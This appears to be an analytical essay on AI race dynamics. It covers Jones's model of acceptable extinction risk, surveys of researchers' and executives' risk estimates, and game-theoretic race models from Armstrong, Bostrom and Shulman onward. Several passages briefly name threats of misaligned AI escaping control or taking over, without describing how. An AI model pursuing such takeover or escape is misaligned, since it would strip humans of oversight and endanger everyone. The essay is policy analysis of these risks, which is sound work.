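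Employees also have a financial stake. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and says its competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay.

### How much risk a self-interested person might accept

Money can't be the whole explanation, because people can't benefit from it if AI kills them. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much extinction risk it would make sense to accept in return for getting richer. In his simplest model, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. People choose how long to use it.

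Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. The AI also raises consumption by 10%, so the extra year is worth the risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and people should switch the AI off immediately. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but the right decision can depend on a difference in risk that nobody knows how to measure.

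When the risk is 1% a year, people should keep going until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing (log utility), they should continue for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. Under a common alternative assumption, in which the benefit shrinks faster, they should stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% risk to become 57% richer.

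Under that alternative assumption, money can improve life only up to a ceiling, and the average American is already six-sevenths of the way there. Even for unlimited wealth, that person should accept a one-off risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%. Someone who consumes ten times the average is much closer to the ceiling and should accept only about 1.4%.

By this measure, AI company founders should be among the people least willing to gamble, because they are already rich. A founder who thinks that building adds only 1 percentage point to a risk that others have created might still accept the gamble, though only barely. Otherwise, the founder must want something besides consumption, such as influence, a place in history or a longer life.

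A longer life makes the biggest difference in Jones's analysis. Extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does, and they are "in the same units" as the risk of death, so a large enough gain in life expectancy can make even large risks bearable. Suppose success with AI would give everyone 20 more years, and failure would kill everyone at once. A 30-year-old with 55 years left would break even at a risk of about 27%, because a 73% chance of living 75 more years is worth about as much as 55 certain years. A 70-year-old with 15 years left would break even at about 57%. The older person also has more reason to hurry, since a 15-year delay could mean missing the benefit altogether. Hopes like these plausibly influence some owners, although they rarely give them as the reason for going fast.

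Jones describes a whole society that makes one choice and shares the gains equally, whereas an AI company's owner gets far more than an average share. This society also has no rivals, so it can avoid all the risk by stopping, which no single owner can do at present. Both differences should make a real owner more willing to build than Jones's figures suggest.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objects that the paper leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues options that risk it. This is a serious objection when deciding what society should accept, but it matters less for predicting what a selfish owner would do, because such an owner would ignore those arguments too.

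### Whether the builders believe in the danger

A simpler explanation is that owners doubt AI could kill everyone. If so, no externality is needed to explain why they build it, and they might still talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. But an owner who put the risk at 15% might also keep building, so other evidence is needed to tell what owners believe.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports 2024 results from a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. This is good evidence that the fear didn't originate in corporate marketing, but we can infer little from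 it about what owners believe, because few of the respondents were owners.

The percentages are shaky. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the wording of an earlier round in 2023 for encouraging high answers. The wording also covers disempowerment, so the result isn't a probability of extinction alone. Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and people who already feared AI may have been keener to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, answers this well by pointing out that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%. Grace still regards the forecasts as rough estimates rather than reliable predictions.

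The published version of the 2023 survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, also found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. An owner could easily hold both beliefs, sincerely expecting success while accepting a risk far too high for commercial aviation.

Another large survey seems to point the other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to see whether the public debate about extreme promises and threats represented their views. Of the researchers surveyed, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and only 9% thought the reverse, according to Tech Brew (2025). Existential threats were not among their main worries, the team reports in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers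 concerned about the existential threat of AI?*.

The two surveys are easier to reconcile than they look, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well name misinformation, which is already happening, as their biggest worry. AI Impacts points out that O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4%, though AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey. Both surveys are also old for this field, since the researchers answered in 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey, in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

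Company leaders have given their own estimates. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and Elon Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Amodei's phrase could cover terrorists using AI to make a weapon as well as a system that escapes control, so his number can't simply replace the 15% in the example. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and thinks most people could then die.

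Statements like these are easy to make and can be useful to a company, but some of the leaders were making them before they had anything to sell. Alexander documents that Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an employee at OpenAI, he worried publicly about an arms race in which safety would be neglected. That makes it hard to believe that he invented the fear to sell shares. These early statements don't show how strongly he feels it now, or how much it affects his decisions.

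At OpenAI, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avert a catastrophic arms race. As Hedley remembers it, the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. Disbelief in the danger is enough to explain why some other people build AI. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

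Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". It is doubtful that his concern comes second, because delaying the listing would have cost Anthropic money and left its rivals' systems just as dangerous, so even a very worried person might have gone ahead. Support for a joint slowdown is better evidence of concern, because someone who saw no danger would have less reason to want one. Anthropic suggested one in June, provided that its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. But a company in the lead might also want the race to slow while it is ahead, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

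Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is better evidence of sincerity because it cost him money. After three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in it would have vested. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and he still held shares in OpenAI, so he would lose money again if his warning hurt its value. He also said that senior people tone down their fears for the press and sound more frightened in private, but that is second-hand, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

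Evan Hubinger's reply matters because he leads Anthropic's research on alignment science and had no obvious reason to embarrass his employer weeks before it sold shares. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post, which put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* rightly notes that this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. Other serious researchers put the number far lower. Hubinger's estimate also covers the total risk from AI. A decision to keep working at Anthropic depends instead on how much risk Anthropic adds or removes.

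Other researchers shared Hubinger's concern. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who used to work at Google DeepMind, described Coxon's view as common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but found the pace terrifying. These replies show that people with such beliefs hold senior technical jobs at several competing companies, but we can't tell from them how common the beliefs are, because people who reply to a viral post are not a random sample of their colleagues.

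One of the replies fits the externality argument especially well. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so once the company had gone public. But nobody is offering him that trade. Giving up his shares would hardly change the risk, so he could keep them and still mean what he wrote.

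Shareholders are the legal owners, and they may not believe what the engineers believe. Anthropic's value nearly doubled between June and November 2026, while its prospectus warned of existential risk and its staff talked publicly about extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers would word such a risk for investors. We can infer very little from the share price about what investors think of the risk, because an investor choosing between stocks can mostly ignore it. Extinction would make every investment worthless, so fear of it is no reason to prefer shares in a supermarket to shares in Anthropic. The Morningstar analyst's focus on lawsuits and security costs is more direct evidence that at least some people who advise investors see the danger as a manageable business problem.

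Governments' views may be even further from the engineers'. Mills reports that Donald Trump, whose administration wants American companies to stay ahead of China's, wrote in September that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and that he would not slow it down. A leader who thinks the risk is negligible has no trade-off to make, so changing liability law or who gets the profits would give him no reason to hold back.

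## How competition lowers safety in models of a race

In the last section's example, adding a tenth builder didn't change how careful any builder was. But real builders can change how careful they are. One that fears losing may test its system for a week instead of a month, and its rivals may then feel they have to do the same.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models how far competition could lower safety. The model is only a few pages long, and several later ones extend it or try to fix its weaknesses.

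### The 2013 model

Several teams are trying to build the first AI, which they all expect to be very powerful. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.75 accepts a 25% risk of disaster if it wins. Dropping to 0.5 would double that risk but raise its score by 0.25.

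A team gets 1 if its own AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as the American leaders in Katzke and Futerman's example do.

Capabilities vary at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Since safety can change a score by at most 1, µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, the teams are usually so far apart in capability that skipping precautions wouldn't change who wins. If µ is 0.1, the least careful team nearly always wins.

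If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, then all n teams are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same level of safety and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state of ignorance, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

To find that level of safety, consider a team that lowers its own by a tiny amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning gives it s on average, while losing to an equally careful rival gives it (1 − e)s, so winning is worth es more. The expected gain is therefore d × es/µ. The cost is that its AI is now more likely by d to cause a disaster, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the expected cost is d/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

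s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1.5, safety is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. With five teams, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. Each team then has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster, but a small cut in safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as before. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives 1.5, which is above the maximum of 1, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

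### What the teams know

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A weak team will rarely win, so it will rarely pay for its carelessness, and it cuts its precautions heavily. Stronger teams expect this and cut theirs too. Armstrong and colleagues find that a team with capability c chooses

s = c/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. As long as µ is less than en − e + 1, the overall risk is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), where µn means µ times n.

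In the example with two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The stronger team has an average capability of 1, so the winner's average safety is 0.5 and the risk is 50%, twice the risk when the teams knew nothing. Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses a safety of 0.75, the same as every team chose before. Safety falls partly because strong teams use half of their advantage for safety. This brings the scores closer together, so a team can overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety.

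Finally, suppose every team knows every team's capability. Then only the gap between the top two teams matters. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just below s minus the gap, and that level is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worth no more than this when s is at most the gap divided by e, and the runner-up then gives up. The leader therefore sets s to exactly the gap divided by e, or chooses complete safety if the gap is larger than e.

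With an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. The gap between two teams averages 0.5 when µ is 1.5. The leader's average safety is slightly lower, about 0.48, because a gap larger than 1 can't buy more than complete safety. So the overall risk is about 52%. In general, when µ is at least e, it is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ),

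and when µ is smaller than e, the last term drops out.

The table applies these formulas to a few more cases.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Risk if no capability is known | Risk if teams know their own | Risk if all are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
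| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0% | 4% | 16% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. This is the model's most surprising result, since we usually expect people to make better decisions when they know more. In the model, teams that know more can see when cutting corners would help them. A weak team learns that it has little to lose, and two close rivals learn that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

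Letting teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own can raise or lower the risk. If teams know only their own capabilities, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which happens only if all the others are weak too. If all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, and two strong teams can be just as close as two weak ones. Raising µ, the importance of capability, therefore reduces the risk much more when capabilities are private. With two teams and an enmity of 1, raising µ from 3 to 6 cuts the risk to a quarter if capabilities are private, but only to about half if they are public. With lower enmity and a low µ, making capabilities public can be slightly safer, as in the third and fourth rows.

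More teams usually mean more danger, but there is an exception. When teams know only their own capabilities, with enmity at 1 and µ at 10, the risk is about 0.5% with five teams and 1.3% with two, because five teams are less likely to all be weak. Both risks are small, so this is a weak argument for having more competitors. A 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues fits the usual pattern. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

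Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, reducing enmity through trust and joint projects, and favouring lines of research where skimping on safety gives little advantage. They also suggest that teams might keep their capabilities secret when enmity or µ is high, but admit that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

### What the model leaves out

Capping enmity at 1 excludes teams that hate their rivals enough to prefer a disaster to losing to them. It still allows for owners who dread disaster far more than defeat. With an enmity of 0.1, for example, a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, when both are compared with winning.

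A more important limit is that no team can choose not to build. Somebody always finishes, however much the teams fear disaster, and each team decides only how carefully to work. In the example with five ignorant teams and an enmity of 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.06, a one-in-five chance of winning times a 30% chance that its AI works. The teams might well prefer that nobody built anything, but the model has no payoff for that outcome, so we can't use it to predict whether owners would enter such a race, only how they would behave once in it. Roussel and colleagues use a similar contest but add a moratorium as an option, and in some models disaster is so much worse than losing that racing is against the racers' own interest.

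In the model, any team can also make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score. This is optimistic, since even the companies closest to building superintelligence say they don't know how to align it. If no team could achieve a safety above 0.8, the risk would be at least 20% even without a race, and competition could raise it further.

The teams in the model also choose their level of precaution only once, so a team can't respond to a rival's caution with caution of its own. Armstrong and colleagues describe a process in which each team cuts its precautions a little, sees the others do the same and cuts again, but they calculate only where this process ends.

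### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, a team that is even slightly ahead is certain to win. Research is rarely so predictable, and a weaker laboratory sometimes has the right idea. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore let the better-placed of two states win only with some probability. That probability grows with the state's lead, and it grows faster when a parameter they call decisiveness is higher. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if decisiveness is 5, and a 73% chance if it is 10. As decisiveness rises without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues.

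Luck makes the race safer because cutting corners does less to improve a side's chance of winning. In the earlier case with two sides, an enmity of 1, a µ of 1.5 and neither side knowing any capabilities, the risk was 25% when the smallest lead decided the race. Under Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, the risk falls to about 17% at a decisiveness of 10, 8% at 5 and zero at 3. States in this model give up safety only if enmity and decisiveness are high enough, relative to µ, for a small lead to be worth the danger.

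Luck also changes whether publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, publishing them is more dangerous than keeping them private if decisiveness is above 6, and safer if it is below 6. The danger of publishing comes from close races, and in those, luck takes away most of the reward for cutting corners. If two evenly matched states know that luck will probably decide the winner, they quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weaker states, whose incentives change more slowly. Not knowing one's own capability is still at least as safe as knowing it.

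This version also removes an odd result of the 2013 model. In that model, if two teams know only their own capabilities and µ is 1.5, the risk is still about 15% when enmity is almost zero. It is hard to see why teams that hardly care who wins would take that much risk. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, if luck plays any part, the teams approach complete safety as enmity approaches zero. The 15% therefore looks like a side effect of assuming that even a tiny lead decides the race.

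Other changes to the model make the race more dangerous. In the 2013 model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but a losing state could also run risky tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues account for this by making overall safety an average of the two states' choices. If both choices count equally and the smallest lead again decides the race, the 25% risk of disaster in the example rises to 62.5%. Each state now gets only half the benefit of its own caution when it wins, so it chooses to be less cautious.

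A state that cares less about avoiding disaster also makes its rival less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a democracy would choose less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. The mathematics is sound, but the claim that democracies care more about avoiding disaster rests on evidence that they take more care to avoid casualties in war, which is weak evidence for how they would act with AI.

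Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments thought success was much more predictable, and the United States was spending heavily and worrying less about safety. That fits the idea that decisive races are more dangerous. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which alone could explain the urgency.

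They also discuss the missile race of the 1950s, when Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, apparently hoping that the Americans would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was far behind and built faster. In 1961, the Americans learned that they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly shared what it could do. But after learning that it was ahead, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Similarly, Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail, but the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany's defeat was clearly coming. Knowing that a rival is behind evidently doesn't always slow the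 leader down, perhaps because by then many people have other reasons to continue.

The prediction that those who are behind take more risks has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Participants were also more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had done so, which resembles the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues describe. A game between volunteers is weak evidence about how a company or government would behave, but it suggests that the models correctly predict the direction of the effect.

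The size of the leader's lead may also affect how dangerous a race is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise another of the paper's results, that a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high but safer when it is low. If that is right, helping one side get far ahead would make a race safer only when the rivals aren't bitter enemies.

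Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype can be dangerous, because states that believe progress will be quick and certain will behave as if decisiveness were high, even if it isn't. But the states in their model, like the teams in the 2013 model, have to take part in the race. The researchers acknowledge this limit and note that most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons.

### Racing before the finish

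A company or country can profit from better AI before superintelligence exists. Abraham and colleagues include these early profits in a model of two countries racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In each round, each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

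Their one-round version has a simple condition for a race. Let A be the value of getting AGI first, B the value of getting it second, and x the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one. If either country accelerates, both pay a shared cost, which stands for the expected harm from a riskier AGI. Accelerating while the other country stays cautious is worthwhile if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > the shared cost.

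Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 60 = 12. If the shared cost is below 12, both countries accelerate whatever the other does. If it is above 12, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

In this model, no shared cost, however large, makes a country stay cautious while its rival accelerates. This is because the model assumes that both countries bear the full cost as soon as one accelerates, even if the cautious one gets AGI first, so caution gives a country no safety against a reckless rival. If the cost instead arose only when an accelerating country got AGI first, the same numbers would lead both countries to accelerate at a cost below about 17, and each to stay cautious whatever the other did at a cost above 40. Between 17 and 40, mutual caution and mutual acceleration would both be stable. The second assumption seems more natural for a system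 that escapes control, so Abraham and colleagues' model probably overstates how readily a worried country would join a race.

In the version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, the countries earn interim returns from the AI they already have. This example uses the numbers above and a shared cost of 5. It also assumes that in each round without AGI, each country receives 3 if both are cautious and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone receives 5.

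If the countries have to commit to one pace until AGI arrives, both accelerate, because a country does better by accelerating alone, before AGI and when it arrives. Suppose instead that they can respond to each other, and they agree to be cautious, each threatening to accelerate forever once the other does. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, permanent caution is worth 97 to each country. Breaking the agreement is worth 86.9, because the country gets a bonus for one round and then lower returns for many. At a 50% chance, caution is worth 73 and breaking the agreement is worth 74.5. The agreement fails once the chance per round exceeds about 39%.

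A belief that AGI is near can cause a race even if nothing else changes, because it leaves less time for punishment to hurt a country that accelerates. This is worrying because the builders and forecasters most worried about AI often also expect AGI soonest. The threat of punishment also works only if each country can see that the other has accelerated.

Longer timelines don't always help, though. If the shared cost is raised to 20, neither country would accelerate alone just for the prize. But if the countries can't respond to each other, one still gains by accelerating alone when the chance of AGI in each round is below 20%, because it can expect to collect the extra interim returns for many rounds. AI companies may be in a similar position, with large sales today and a disaster that seems far away. In this situation, mutual caution can last only if cautious AI sells nearly as well as hurried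 AI or rivals can retaliate.

All these conditions depend on what the countries believe about the costs, the prize and the timing. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries believe the same things and that the chance of AGI stays constant from round to round. More realistically, the chance would rise as research accumulates, and an agreement that looked stable at the start could then fail as AGI came closer.

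### Rivals that can change speed

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what that research can handle. As noted earlier, firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, and the model gives exact thresholds for this result.

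Suppose that developing at full speed makes a firm's profits grow by 40% a year, while a rival doing the same shrinks them by 20% a year. Suppose also that safety research advances at half of full speed, and that the risk of disaster is the same however far the firms get ahead of that research. Profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and by 10% if both keep to the pace of safety research. Racing together therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth, and the firms cannot sustain the safe pace if racing carries a risk of disaster of less than about 10% a year.

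The risk has to be higher before a firm will slow down against a rival that keeps racing. A leader that drops to the safe pace gives up half of its 40% growth, or 20 points, so racing against a racing rival is still its best choice if the risk is below about 20% a year. Between 10% and 20%, the firms might either race or pace themselves, depending on what they expect of each other, and above 20% only pacing is stable.

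These thresholds are alarmingly high because the firms count a disaster only as the end of their profits. They also depend on growth rates invented for this example. But the model suggests a way to help without making anyone less greedy. If safety research advanced at three-quarters of full speed, firms would lose less profit by waiting for it, and the thresholds would fall to about 5% and 10%.

Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. If safety advances at half speed, a firm that can hide its progress for six months can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, publicity could make rivals more reckless, because teams choose only once and can use information only to judge whether the race is close. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn, so each can hold back when its rival does. Publishing capabilities therefore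 seems most useful when rivals still have time to react, and most dangerous near the end of a close race.

### Rivals that can attack each other

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as rivals that can sabotage each other, an option most companies don't have. In the paper's simplest game, a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

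Root then adds "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might bring), followed by repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repeated play allowed countries to cooperate. Repetition helps when a country can still punish a rival that breaks an agreement. But if one round's advantage carries over to the next, or a first strike can end the game, the country that waited may be too weak to punish its rival. So rivals won't necessarily learn to cooperate just because they meet repeatedly.

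Root finds that cooperation is possible only when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of dangerous capabilities. These risks could give both countries a reason to support non-proliferation, much as a large enough shared loss makes mutual caution stable in Abraham and colleagues' model.

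## The view that racing is against the racers' own interest

In a prisoner's dilemma, both racers would prefer that neither raced, but this gives neither a reason to stop. Several recent writers make the stronger claim that even a purely self-interested state would do better to hold back if it could count on its rival to do the same.

Companies and states are hurrying to build AI, but this is little evidence that racing is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race even when it isn't. She imagines cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each determined to get one in before its enemies do, although nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city that saw its neighbour hauling one in would learn nothing about what was inside.

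### How the prize makes the race dangerous

Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race, and work out what else would follow from them. They don't try to estimate how dangerous superintelligence is. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival, a view that scholars of international relations call defensive realism. If superintelligence didn't give that advantage, states could tolerate coming second, and if they didn't think this way, rivals might not be racing at all.

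Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it could prevent that power from retaliating with nuclear weapons. It would also have to arrive in a sudden leap, since otherwise rivals would keep up, or see the danger coming and interfere. But if China saw an American project approaching such a leap, it would have a strong reason to attack first. It might launch cyberattacks, or fire conventional missiles at data centres and chip factories, and hope the war stayed limited.

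Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide the project, but it would struggle to hide the data centres, the electricity use and the researchers. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to give it time for safety work. Tight security doesn't help much either. It might stop China from stealing the research, as the Soviet Union stole some of the Manhattan Project's, and advancing at American expense, but it would also give China more reason to use force.

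If AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be worse and more likely. A system that could overwhelm China's armed forces could presumably overwhelm America's too. And the sudden leap in capability that made the advantage decisive would leave researchers little time to learn how to control a system far more capable than any they had tested.

If a state did keep control, whoever ran the system, perhaps a company or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could therefore lose the liberal democracy it was racing to protect, even if it won the race.

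A winner has to survive war, loss of control and tyranny. Katzke and Futerman give no probabilities, but a state with an 80% chance of surviving each would have only a 51% chance of surviving all three. Their illustrative payoffs, read as their text requires, are 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, and, if only one races, 2 for the racer and 0 for the other. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too.

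War is probably the most doubtful step in this argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, especially if its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly.

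The argument works well against anyone who accepts both assumptions, but it depends heavily on the second. A state that cares only about survival gains nothing from winning except safety from its rival. If the rival holds back, the state is already safe from it, so even a small risk of disaster is reason enough not to build. A state that also wants wealth or power over others, or a company racing for profits, might find the prize worth a small risk. For such owners the size of the risk matters, and Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on it.

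### Whether winning would be decisive

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racers underestimate the danger and may overestimate the prize. They start from the payoffs a supporter of racing might have in mind and revise them in three steps. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
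| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first revision leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone still beats joint restraint by 4 to 3. The second makes those two payoffs equal. The third turns the game into a trust dilemma, in which a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

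Their main reason for the first revision is that AI could cause a catastrophe in several largely independent ways. They list a takeover by misaligned systems, misuse of obedient ones, preventive war, a build-up of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. If each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Solving the technical alignment problem would remove only the first. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which people can't speed up as easily as software.

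Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this helps, but point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level before more capable ones replace them. Safety tests also lose much of their value in a race, because a test that shows a system is too dangerous to release is useful only if its developer is able to stop.

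The second revision rests on doubts about how far ahead a winner would get. A state with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can copy a leader's methods or steal its models. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025, experts generally rated AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 would withstand a top-priority operation by a major state. A desperate rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

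If AI began improving AI very rapidly, one racer might gain a large lead before anyone could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result. That is probably true, and it is another reason to think racing is dangerous, but it doesn't reduce what a winner who kept control would gain.

The last revision is the most questionable, because the 5 includes the benefits of joint safety research and a lower risk of war, which states would get only by actively cooperating. Two states that merely decline to race might get no more than 3. But the first revision seems too cautious. It lowers the payoff only when both states race, although many of the listed dangers would also arise if one raced alone. If the payoff for racing alone fell by one point for the danger and another for the doubts about the prize, it would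 be 2, and the game would be a trust dilemma even without any extra benefits from cooperation.

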